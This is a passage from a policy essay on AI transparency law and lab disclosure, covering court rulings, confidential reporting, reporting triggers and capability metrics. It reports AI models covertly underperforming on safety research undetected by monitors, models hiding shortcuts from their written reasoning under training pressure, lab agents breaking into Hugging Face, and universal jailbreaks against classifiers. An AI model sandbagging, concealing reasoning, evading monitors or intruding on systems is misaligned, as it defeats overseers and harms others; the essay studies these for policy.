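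A more recent ruling, on two California climate laws, gives a better idea of which disclosures a state can require. A divided Ninth Circuit panel issued it on 9 November 2026. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), a law firm's summary of the decision, the state can probably make large companies report emissions from their own operations, because these figures are factual and matter to investors. It probably can't make them report emissions from suppliers and others in their value chain, or publish reports on their financial risks from climate change. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the risk reports were a problem because they called for predictions about future laws, lawsuits and damage to reputation, and for value judgements about how a company should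 respond. The court also thought the state could have encouraged voluntary disclosure instead. The decision is preliminary, and California can still defend both laws at trial.

If courts treat AI the same way, labs would find it hard to resist a duty to report facts about their own operations, such as test scores, which models their staff are using, or the results of trials of an unused monitor. They could much more easily challenge a duty to predict how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe. SB 53 falls between the two, because it requires labs to summarise assessments that may themselves be predictions. A state might also have to show that facts about a model nobody can buy still matter to investors or customers, since the court treated emissions figures as commercial speech partly because of their link to investors.

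### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The leading case on trade secrets is the Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984). To register its pesticides, Monsanto had to submit health, safety and environmental data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). It had spent more than $23.6 million on the data. In 1978, Congress allowed the agency to disclose such data and, under certain conditions, to use them when considering rivals' applications. Monsanto sued and won in the lower court.

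The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Whether the EPA had taken that property depended on what the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted the data. From October 1972 to September 1978, the law guaranteed that the agency would keep data confidential if companies marked them as trade secrets, so disclosing those data could be a taking. Disclosing earlier data was not a taking, because Monsanto had no such guarantee when it submitted them. The Court reached the same conclusion about data submitted after September 1978, because Monsanto knew the new rules and chose to apply anyway in return for permission to sell its pesticides. Even where there was a taking, Monsanto's remedy was to claim compensation, so the Court held that the lower court should not have blocked the law.

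*Monsanto* therefore gives labs some protection, but no general right to secrecy. Their strongest claim would be against a law that forced them to publish secrets that predate it, such as test results for a safety tool that a lab shelved in 2024. A law that covered only later work would be much harder to challenge. The comparison with pesticides isn't exact, because Monsanto got a licence to sell in exchange for its data, and a lab that keeps a model in-house gets nothing similar in return.

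Congress also limited what the EPA could disclose. The agency generally had to withhold manufacturing processes unless disclosing them was necessary to protect health or the environment from an unreasonable risk. It could not give data to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the submitter's consent. An AI law could copy the first limit fairly easily. The second would work only if the government controlled who received a report, since anyone abroad can read a public website.

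The Ninth Circuit has since gone further than *Monsanto*. Its *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025) upheld an Oregon law that makes drug manufacturers report to a state regulator, which can publish their trade secrets only if doing so is in the public interest. PhRMA (2026), the industry association that brought the case, has asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. It says the ruling means drug manufacturers can never bring a takings claim over such secrets. Georgetown Law's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, an entry in a tracker of health lawsuits, lists the petition as pending.

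### xAI's suit against California

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, combines the speech and property arguments in its suit over AB 2013, which it filed on 29 December 2025, three days before the law's first deadline. The law lists 12 topics, including the sources and size of a developer's datasets, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data. Developers need give only a high-level summary. But the law covers systems released since January 2022, and xAI says that it began investing in its trade secrets in early 2023, before legislators had introduced the bill. Sokhansanj thinks this retroactive reach could strengthen the takings claim. On the other hand, OpenAI and Anthropic have posted their summaries without apparent difficulty, so xAI would probably have to show why its own summary would give away secrets when theirs did not.

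District Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law for xAI while the case continued. Bernal considered the summaries likely to be commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. According to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), the judge saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but an injunction requires a likelihood of success. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's complaint that xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

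The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI reported that the court had not published a decision by 28 November and that the law remained in force.

A broad ruling for xAI could threaten the transparency rules in SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. The campaigners it quotes, who support California, think such a ruling is unlikely but would be very damaging. Not all free-speech advocates side with xAI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, a legal fellow argues that AI companies "shouldn't also be the ones deciding what the public gets to know".

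Some of xAI's arguments would be weaker against a safety law. The company objects that AB 2013 doesn't require developers to warn the public of dangers and gives them no way to mark information as confidential. It contrasts AB 2013 with narrower laws under which officials decide case by case whether the public needs to know a secret. A law that required labs to report dangerous capabilities, with redactions for trade secrets, would avoid both objections.

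### What labs have published unprompted

Supporters of voluntary disclosure can cite several occasions in 2026 when a lab published early or embarrassing information that no law clearly required it to disclose.

In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, the company planned to expand its testing and security and slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. It also paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. A White House official confirmed that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. OpenAI's own safety policy required it to hold Astra back until the safeguards were ready, but SB 53 did not yet require a public report on the model.

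OpenAI's November paper, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, was much less flattering. It reported that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap. OpenAI also admitted that its monitors had mostly missed the behaviour and that it had not found the exact cause.

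In October, Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that it had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during one training run. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Other labs can now avoid this mistake. The episode also supports the objection to fixed reporting rules. If a law had required labs to report how often their models openly discussed shortcuts, Google's figures would have improved while the model became harder to monitor.

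### What a voluntary system leaves out

Nobody outside the labs can tell how typical these disclosures are, because outsiders can't count the problems that labs keep quiet about. The hard-to-control models that Mills described in November, for instance, came to light through people familiar with the companies' internal debates, not through company publications. None of the three disclosures concerned a safety tool that a lab had built and left unused.

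Labs can also benefit from what they choose to disclose. When OpenAI warned that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, it also told customers that the model was powerful. The warning came only weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, when the company had good reason to look careful. Google used its training error to explain why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. The best evidence that a lab will sometimes publish against its own interest is the covert underperformance paper, which is harder to explain this way because it was bad news about both a leading model and the monitors meant to watch it.

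Labs can also stop a voluntary practice. Anthropic had committed to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Perault offers as a model of voluntary transparency. Axios quotes Anthropic's reasoning that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, the world could be less safe. A lab that saw rivals benefit from its openness could use similar reasoning to publish less. SB 53 would not require a lab to repeat a disclosure like OpenAI's November paper.

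The arguments about investment and theft are also much stronger against publication than against confidential reports. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court explained that an owner loses a trade secret by disclosing it to people with no obligation to keep it confidential. That rule doesn't cover disclosure to a regulator with a legal duty of secrecy. Sokhansanj expects redactions and regulator-only reports to reduce the risk of takings claims. Confidential reports also keep the information from rivals, although it might still be stolen from a government office.

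Other objections also apply to confidential reports. A confidential form can go out of date as quickly as a public one, and a start-up would need just as long to fill it in. As Perault points out, the court in *NetChoice* held that the First Amendment limits what the government can demand even when only the government sees the answer. A regulator would therefore have a stronger legal case for asking what a lab's internal models have done in tests than for asking what the lab thinks they might do in future.

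## The case for confidential reports to regulators and outside evaluators

People who favour confidential reporting would split each report into a short public summary and a full account for readers with a duty to keep it secret. A government would learn far more from the full account than from SB 53's internal-use summaries.

### What the reports would cover

Charnock and colleagues list 15 questions that a lab should answer about the models its own staff use. They sort the questions under four headings and consider, for each heading, why a lab might not want to answer in public.

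| Heading | What the lab would report | Why a lab might want secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models are related to public ones; scores on a few public tests; the share of in-house computing that goes to running internal models; any large leads over public models, for example in hacking | Rivals learn the lab's research strategy |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they run without human steering; what share of changes to the training code a human expert reviews, and how | Rivals learn the lab's methods; low human oversight looks bad |
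| Safety mitigations | Which measures are in place; how the lab has tried to break them; scores on tests of misaligned behaviour and of how easy the model is to monitor | Attackers learn where the weaknesses are |
| Governance | Which uses the lab forbids; rules and reporting channels for staff; which worrying behaviours the lab watches for, and its planned response; how often it reviews its practices; who has access | Gaps in the lab's procedures become visible |

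The public could still get rough answers to many questions. A lab might announce that its models write code and produce training data, and tell an evaluator which parts of the training process the models work on and how independently. It could also tell a regulator immediately how a new model relates to older ones, and tell the public after a short delay.

Because 15 answers may be a lot to ask for at first, Charnock and colleagues pick out four that they expect to be very useful at little cost or risk to the lab:

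- which worrying behaviours the lab monitors, and what it plans to do if it sees them;
- how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public models;
- which safety measures apply to internal models;
- what share of changes to the training code a human expert reviews, and by what method.

Labs have partly answered these questions. Anthropic, for instance, promises in its safety policy that its risk reports will cover internal models that may be more dangerous than its public ones. An honest answer to the second question would also resolve much of the uncertainty about how far internal models are ahead of public ones.

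Some safety information is much riskier to share than the rest. Charnock and colleagues separate alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch particular violations by a user or by the model itself. Anthropic publishes the constitution it uses to train Claude, and an attacker learns little from it about getting past Claude's filters. But a precise description of a monitor could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, evade it. Labs could therefore discuss alignment practices fairly openly and share the details of safeguards with trusted outsiders through secure channels.

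Confidential access has already improved some safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI gave American and British government testers versions of their classifiers that the public could not see. The testers found several ways past them, including universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a safeguard across a wide range of requests. The labs used the results to strengthen their defences.

Until the risks of disclosure are clearer, Charnock and colleagues would let each lab choose which answers to publish and which to give in confidence. One weakness of this proposal is that a lab could keep an embarrassing answer from the public by calling it sensitive, although a regulator or evaluator might still see it.

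### Anthropic's move towards outside testing

Anthropic once thought that publication would be enough for the time being. *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (Anthropic, July 2025) proposed that the largest developers publish a safety framework, certify that they were following it, and publish a system card when they released a model, with redactions for safety and security. The law would forbid them to lie about their compliance. Anthropic opposed rigid government standards because evaluation methods go out of date within months. The leading labs already had similar frameworks, so the proposal would mainly have stopped them from withdrawing what they had chosen to publish.

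By June 2026 Anthropic wanted much stricter rules. According to Quartz, it asked Congress to make developers test their most powerful models, publish summaries of the results and have at least one qualified independent evaluator review the findings. The rules would let the government block or delay a release that posed a catastrophic risk. They would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, at companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. They would also treat AI that speeds up AI development as a category of catastrophic risk, which SB 53 does not. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that it was time to go "beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation".

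A power to block releases doesn't affect a model that a lab uses only internally. Anthropic's later plans do more to address internal use. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company will embed evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track how quickly AI is taking over AI research. Amodei now wants legislation to include something similar. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" among Amodei's proposed principles. Evaluators with that much access could notice a new model when staff start using it, without waiting for the lab to file a report.

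### When a report should be due

A model's release is a bad time to require these reports, although lawmakers could simply add questions to the system card that labs already write then. Labs are in a hurry to launch, so if an unfinished report can delay them, managers will press safety staff to finish it quickly and accept a worse report. A deadline at release also encourages people to think that the danger starts then, and it leaves out any model that the lab keeps for its own use.

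A report before internal use would come in time, but it would make the rush worse, since researchers want to use a new model as soon as it works. Labs also keep training and changing the models their staff are using, so it can be hard to say when internal use begins. Labs would strongly resist telling the public about a model months before they could sell it, but they would have less reason to object if the report went only to a regulator.

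With fixed dates, the timing of a report doesn't depend on the launch. Charnock and colleagues add that a quarterly deadline is simple to enforce. The drawback is that a regulator may have to judge a new model on evidence about an older one. This is acceptable if progress is slow and the lab's safeguards are strong enough for the models it will have several months later. Faster progress makes it harder for safeguards to meet that standard. At Anthropic's recent pace, its models gain about 7 points on the company's capability index every 90 days, up from just under 4 before Claude Opus 4.5.

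The deadline could instead depend on how much has changed. Maheshwari and colleagues propose a report on each substantially stronger or riskier internal model. Their guide, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is meant to satisfy the Californian, New York and EU rules with one kind of report, in which the lab would have to argue that the model is safe to deploy. Charnock and colleagues explain that the lab would update the report whenever something invalidated its last published safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. A big jump in ability would require a full report, while a quarter with little change might need only a short confirmation that the old argument still holds.

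Charnock and colleagues combine the two approaches and ask for a report after any significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They also want labs to report new kinds of sensitive work, even if the old safety case covers the risk. They worry mainly that significant changes may be frequent, which would tempt labs to rush their reports. The system also relies on each lab to notice and admit that a change is significant.

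The choice of trigger makes a large difference even over a few weeks. Suppose staff start using a model on day 0 and the lab releases it on day 42, the same interval as between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and its announcement. A regulator would hear about it at these times:

| Trigger | When the regulator hears | Compared with release | If the lab never releases the model |
|---|---|---|---|
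| Before internal use | Day 0 or earlier | At least 42 days before | Day 0 or earlier |
| Significant change, with two weeks to write the report | By day 14 | At least 28 days before | By day 14 |
| Government access up to 30 days before release | Day 12 at the earliest | At most 30 days before | Never |
| Release | Day 42 | Same day | Never |
| Within 30 days after release | By day 72 | Up to 30 days after | Never |
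| Every 90 days | Between day 0 and day 90 | From 42 days before to 48 days after | Between day 0 and day 90 |

With only a 90-day reporting schedule, whether the regulator hears about a model before its release depends on when in the cycle internal use starts. If every starting day is equally likely, the regulator hears before release 47% of the time (42 days out of 90). Otherwise, customers get the model before the regulator hears about it, or on the same day.

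A significant-change trigger gives much more warning, but only if the lab accepts that its new model counts as a significant change. The table assumes a two-week period, and a longer one would leave less warning. A lab could also send a short notice on day 0, saying that staff have begun to use a stronger model, and supply the full report later. The notice would take very little time to write, so rushing it would harm its quality less.

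### Which measure of capability to report

A rule based on significant change needs a way to measure change. Charnock and colleagues suggest scores on RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering. But they warn that the best models may be approaching the top of both scales, where scores can no longer show progress.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues for using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, rather than a measure that depends on a set of tasks. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token (a word or piece of a word) as if it had to choose between two equally likely ones. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers often use its logarithm, which they call "loss". Pachocki's figures are for models fresh from pretraining,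 the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text.

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures to help set common limits on perplexity and other measures, accepting that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Labs would not cross these limits until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" once the logarithm of perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.7 but doesn't know what those capabilities will be.

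Perplexity could be useful in a confidential report even if labs never agree on a limit. A lab can measure it as soon as pretraining ends, before the model can do most of the work staff want from it. A regulator who saw a sharp fall would therefore have early warning that a stronger model was on the way.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool and offers to work on shared measures, but thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most important for disclosure is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks such as coding and is rewarded for good results. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's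 examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

Anyone who looks only at loss can miss years of progress from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A regulator who saw only those figures would have thought that OpenAI had nearly stopped improving its models. Loss began to fall quickly again with GPT-5.3.

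Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress perplexity misses in reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, general ability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%), so perplexity did not reflect about half of the progress. Ivanov isn't sure that the result carries over to the leading closed labs.

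The figures are also hard to compare between labs. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, so each token is easier to predict. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8, and the second looks much better. Scoring each model per character would remove this difference, though labs would still need to use the same test text. A regulator can mostly ignore the problem when checking whether a lab's new model is a big step up from its last, as long as the lab measures both the same way.

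A lab could also make its figure look worse on purpose. Kaplan warns that changes in training could easily raise a model's loss without making it weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z and so would predict ordinary text badly. Labs would have a strong reason to try such tricks if a low loss stopped them from training a model, and a weaker one if it only meant writing a report.

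Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push labs to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models with unintended behaviour. This is mainly an argument against limits, since a lab that only has to report its loss can keep training as before.

Kaplan would track three things besides loss: a model's general ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The first would capture most of what perplexity misses. The other two are closer to what a regulator needs to know about internal use, but they are harder to measure, and a lab has more room to choose flattering methods. Reporting loss and a score for the finished model would at least make it harder to hide a large advance made in either stage of training.

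Labs may have little need to keep perplexity secret, even though it reveals something to competitors. OpenAI published its figures voluntarily, and Anthropic did the same 12 days later. Other numbers that labs now treat as confidential may also be safe to publish.

### METR's trial with four labs

In early 2026, METR tried a version of confidential reporting. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which of their private information METR could disclose, it wrote a public report on all four.

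The trial showed that competing labs will let the same outside body examine their best internal models. METR did not tie the work to any product launch, so it could consider each company's internal use as a whole, and it designed the process to be repeated regularly. METR could publish its report without the companies' approval, which it had needed under some earlier arrangements. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and after they commented, METR made small changes for accuracy and added some information.

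The companies still had a lot of control. Each could leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its private information, so readers would not know if a fifth lab had joined and then dropped out. The companies could also redact or anonymise private facts about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR reported that no redaction had removed anything important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted in the text.

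METR acknowledges how much it depends on good relations with the labs. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and it set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies on ability or safety. These choices may have been necessary to get four labs to take part, but they leave readers knowing less about which labs are more careful. An evaluator with a legal right of access would have less need to please the companies it examines.

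The public report was also slow. METR's assessment period ended on 16 March, and the report came out nine weeks later, on 19 May. Anthropic's staff had started using Mythos Preview during the assessment period, and Anthropic announced the model six weeks before the report came out. In the trial, METR wrote its private reports for the companies, but a law could give a regulator those findings much sooner than the public report.

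### Trust and staffing

The public would have to trust whoever reads the confidential reports. If a regulator reads about a dangerous internal model and does nothing, outsiders can't tell whether the lab had good safeguards, the regulator misunderstood the report, or someone pressured the regulator to keep quiet. The federal government's voluntary framework already has this problem, because the administration won't release information about it.

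Outside evaluators can help by publishing their conclusions, but readers may not be able to check the reasoning. For example, Anthropic redacted parts of METR's later assessment of the company. Using evaluators from several organisations, as Anthropic plans to do, would give the public more than one opinion but not the evidence behind those opinions.

Regulators may also lack the staff to read the reports properly. If five labs each sent four reports a year as long as the 244-page card for Mythos Preview, an agency would receive nearly 4,900 pages, and reports on significant changes would add more. Reviewers would have to notice when a lab had used an easy test, or had stopped a test too early to find out what a model could do. Labs also want to hire the people who can do this. A regulator could require a short standard form to reduce the work, but it would leave out the details that make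 confidential reports valuable. If nobody has time to read the full versions, keeping them secret does the public much more harm than good.

Confidential reports are much better suited to unreleased capabilities than to unused safety tools. A regulator can act on a warning about a dangerous model without sharing it with the lab's competitors. If it learned that a lab had a good monitor but wasn't using it, the regulator could ask the lab to switch the monitor on, and perhaps order it to if the law allowed. But even a well-staffed regulator could not tell other labs how the monitor worked without breaking its promise of secrecy.

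## The case for publishing the evidence, or opening the models and research

Some people want labs to make much more of what they know public, partly so that good safety methods can spread between labs. The mildest proposal is to publish the evidence behind judgements about risk. Other proposals would let outsiders use the labs' internal models, and the most far-reaching would open nearly all AI research to everyone.

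### Publishing the evidence

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes the main argument for publishing evidence. Cotra works at METR but wrote it in a personal capacity. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Labs report scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Even a forecast for the next few months is unreliable, because AI might suddenly begin to improve itself much faster.

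Inspectors in established industries can pass or fail a factory against an agreed standard, but AI has no such standard for this risk, and most of what labs claim about it is too vague to confirm or refute. An evaluator's verdict is therefore only as good as the evaluator's judgement. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but could decide for themselves what the evidence means.

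Cotra expects three benefits from publication. The most important for safety tools is that labs can learn each other's methods, which they do mainly by reading what other labs publish. Competitors find it socially and legally hard to swap detailed information in private, and attempts to set this up have run into difficulty. Cotra often talks to lab researchers who read other companies' papers, system cards and risk reports to find out how those companies train or monitor their models. Those documents rarely contain enough detail for another lab to copy a method and test it on its own models.

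Publication would also bring in scientists who don't work for any lab. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain much less than lab employees from moving fast, so the industry would probably end up with standards that give more weight to safety. Publication would help people judge the evaluators too. A lab that chose a friendly evaluator would have more trouble getting away with it if the evaluator had to explain its evidence and methods.

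Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators inside the labs verify or falsify specific safety claims now and report the results publicly. Cotra thinks labs' current claims are too imprecise to verify or falsify. Both approaches involve collecting evidence, since an evaluator needs it to test a claim properly. They differ more in how they handle questions that no lab has made a claim about.

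Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything because they have limited time and labs will want to protect their intellectual property. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, for example, explained its methods in an appendix but left out the prompts and code. Labs also worry about helping attackers and competitors. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company will therefore let evaluators publish reasoned conclusions with some of the evidence.

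Evidence transparency could help with shelved safety tools. Cotra wants the public to understand what companies are "currently doing or not doing" about loss of control and how well their efforts work. That would include a monitor that a lab had tested and left switched off. But an evaluator can't publish anything about a monitor it doesn't know about, and Cotra's proposal doesn't require labs to list what they have built.

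### Telling readers what is missing

METR has tried to find terms that labs will accept. In June 2025, it published a preliminary note, *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* According to PulseAugur's short summary, *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, developers should share more about their training and about what their internal models can do, including unreleased ones. METR recognised that this could leak competitive information or discourage labs from looking for risks, and suggested that labs could give some information only to governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries.

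Under its approach to risk assessments from October 2026, METR can tell readers whether a lab redacted anything from a public report and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Its earlier terms were weaker. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, note that Anthropic could redact any part of their review or veto it altogether. Anthropic did not remove anything from the review.

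Anthropic used its redaction rights heavily in METR's November assessment, so METR could share its highest-level conclusions but not most of the key evidence. Anthropic described its aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. The table let readers see roughly how much was missing and trust the conclusions less as a result, but they still couldn't check the conclusions. Stating what was redacted therefore falls well short of what Cotra wants. Anthropic's reason would rarely justify redacting test results for an unused monitor, because a rival that copied the monitor would mostly become safer.

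OpenAI agreed terms with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of an earlier promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo, one of the assessors, will have a team of six inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

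Another of Apollo's terms could easily keep a shelved safety tool secret. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned a good monitor that the company had dropped, Apollo would have to find the test results itself or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report that it had declined and how this limited the conclusions, so readers would at least know that something was missing.

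Regular reports might reveal more than a single visit. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The reports would cover how labs monitor their internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. Readers could then notice if a monitor disappeared from one report to the next, though they could more easily miss one that the lab never switched on. After its Frontier Risk Report, METR also called for clearer standards on what labs should disclose to assessors and to the public.

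### Serving internal models to rivals

Internal model transparency would require a lab to let researchers at other labs use a model once the lab began using it internally. This is meant to make labs less eager to automate AI research, because a lab could no longer keep the advantage of a better research tool to itself.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose Lab A and Lab B each make 10 units of research progress a month. Lab A could build a coding model that makes anyone who uses it 50% more productive, but building it would take a fifth of the lab's effort. The remaining effort would produce 8 units a month without the model and 12 with it.

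| What Lab A does | Lab A's progress | Lab B's progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't build the model | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Builds it and keeps it private | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| Builds it and must share it | 12 | 15 | 27 |

If Lab A can keep the model private, it pulls ahead by 2 units a month, and Lab B has to build one too or fall behind. If Lab A must share the model, Lab B gets the full 50% boost without paying for it, and Lab A falls behind by 3 units a month. Lab A would therefore rather let Lab B build the model. Lab B can reason the same way, so both may put their money into something else, such as better training data for scientific research, and progress stays at 20.

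The example also shows how the plan could fail. Lab A still makes more progress by building and sharing the model than by not building it, so the argument works only if labs care a lot about their position relative to each other. The proposal's author concedes that labs also build coding models because customers pay for them. If Lab A builds the model for its customers anyway, total progress rises from 22 to 27. The author also admits that the rule would probably speed up AI in the short term by bringing slower labs back into the race, and that a slowdown is easier to agree on with fewer labs.

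Labs seem to care about keeping their tools from rivals. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access to its models because OpenAI staff were using its coding tool, Claude Code, shortly before the launch of GPT-5. Under internal model transparency, a lab with the same worries might serve rivals a weakened copy or charge them an absurd price. The author raises both problems but doesn't solve them. An inspector could check for a weakened copy by running the same tests on it and the internal model, but even if the two were identical, the lab's staff might get better results by using better tools and more computing power. The author also concedes that the US government has far too little technical capacity to check compliance with rules on internal models.

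The rule wouldn't need a treaty, because most of the race is between American labs. If it covered only American labs, Chinese labs could keep automating research and the United States would lose some of its lead. The author thinks China would probably agree to join, since sharing helps whoever is behind. Inspectors would then have to confirm that Chinese labs were serving the models their own researchers used, which is a smaller job than monitoring whole data centres. A model that a lab had hidden completely would still be hard to find.

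Rivals could also look for dangers in each other's models. An internal, research-only OpenAI model led the Hugging Face attack, and safety teams at other labs might have found problems in it that OpenAI missed. However, the proposal would do little to reveal shelved safety tools, because a lab would have to share the model but could keep private the monitors, filters and tests built for it. A rival might discover that the model behaves badly without learning that its maker had already built something to catch that behaviour.

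### Using only released models

Brinton's rule goes further by letting a lab use only publicly released models for its own research and development, so Anthropic's internal lead would no longer help it build its next model. Patel's 90-day wait would give outsiders a head start. Both rules would also give a lab less reason to release a weakened public version, provided the lab had to use that version itself.

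Brinton's rule could push labs to release models they should hold back. Under the rule, Anthropic could not have used Mythos Preview for research in early 2026 without first releasing it to the public, despite the model's skill at hacking. Anthropic would have given up all of the model's research value by withholding it, so the rule would have encouraged a hasty release. Internal model transparency is much safer in this respect because only other labs would get the model. A public release also lets a follower, possibly one in China, start distilling the model sooner.

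The rule would also have to distinguish research that uses a model from research on the model. A lab must run an unreleased model to test it and develop safeguards for it, so the rule would need an exception for safety work. But labs could interpret that exception too broadly, since much of the work that makes a model reliable also makes it more useful.

Both rules give a lab a reason to use some of its shelved safety tools, though neither requires it to disclose anything about them. If a model were safe enough to release only with a strict filter, the lab would have to add the filter before using the model for its own research. A filter that annoys customers would then be worth much more to the lab than it is now. The rules offer no such incentive to use a monitor meant only for internal work.

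### Total research transparency

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, wants nearly all AI research to be public. Its Plan A, released in July 2026, would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo said the plan's first principle is to "buy time" and its second is total research transparency.

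*AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the plan, explains what this would mean in practice. Everyone could see almost all the algorithms, code, experiments and documents of every leading AI project as soon as they existed. Anyone could also buy computing time in the data centres where labs do their research, run experiments on partly trained models and see how training was going. The public would have the same access as the labs' own researchers.

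The plan protects model weights, some training data, some training settings and the internal numbers a model computes while it works. No human could view these directly, even inside the labs. To make the weights hard to steal, the research data centres would send out only about 1 megabyte a second. At that rate, a thief using the whole connection would need about 23 days to copy 2 terabytes of weights. People would bid for a share of the capacity, and everything sent out would also go into a free public database. Ordinary customers would use finished models in separate data centres, where they could keep much more of their work private.

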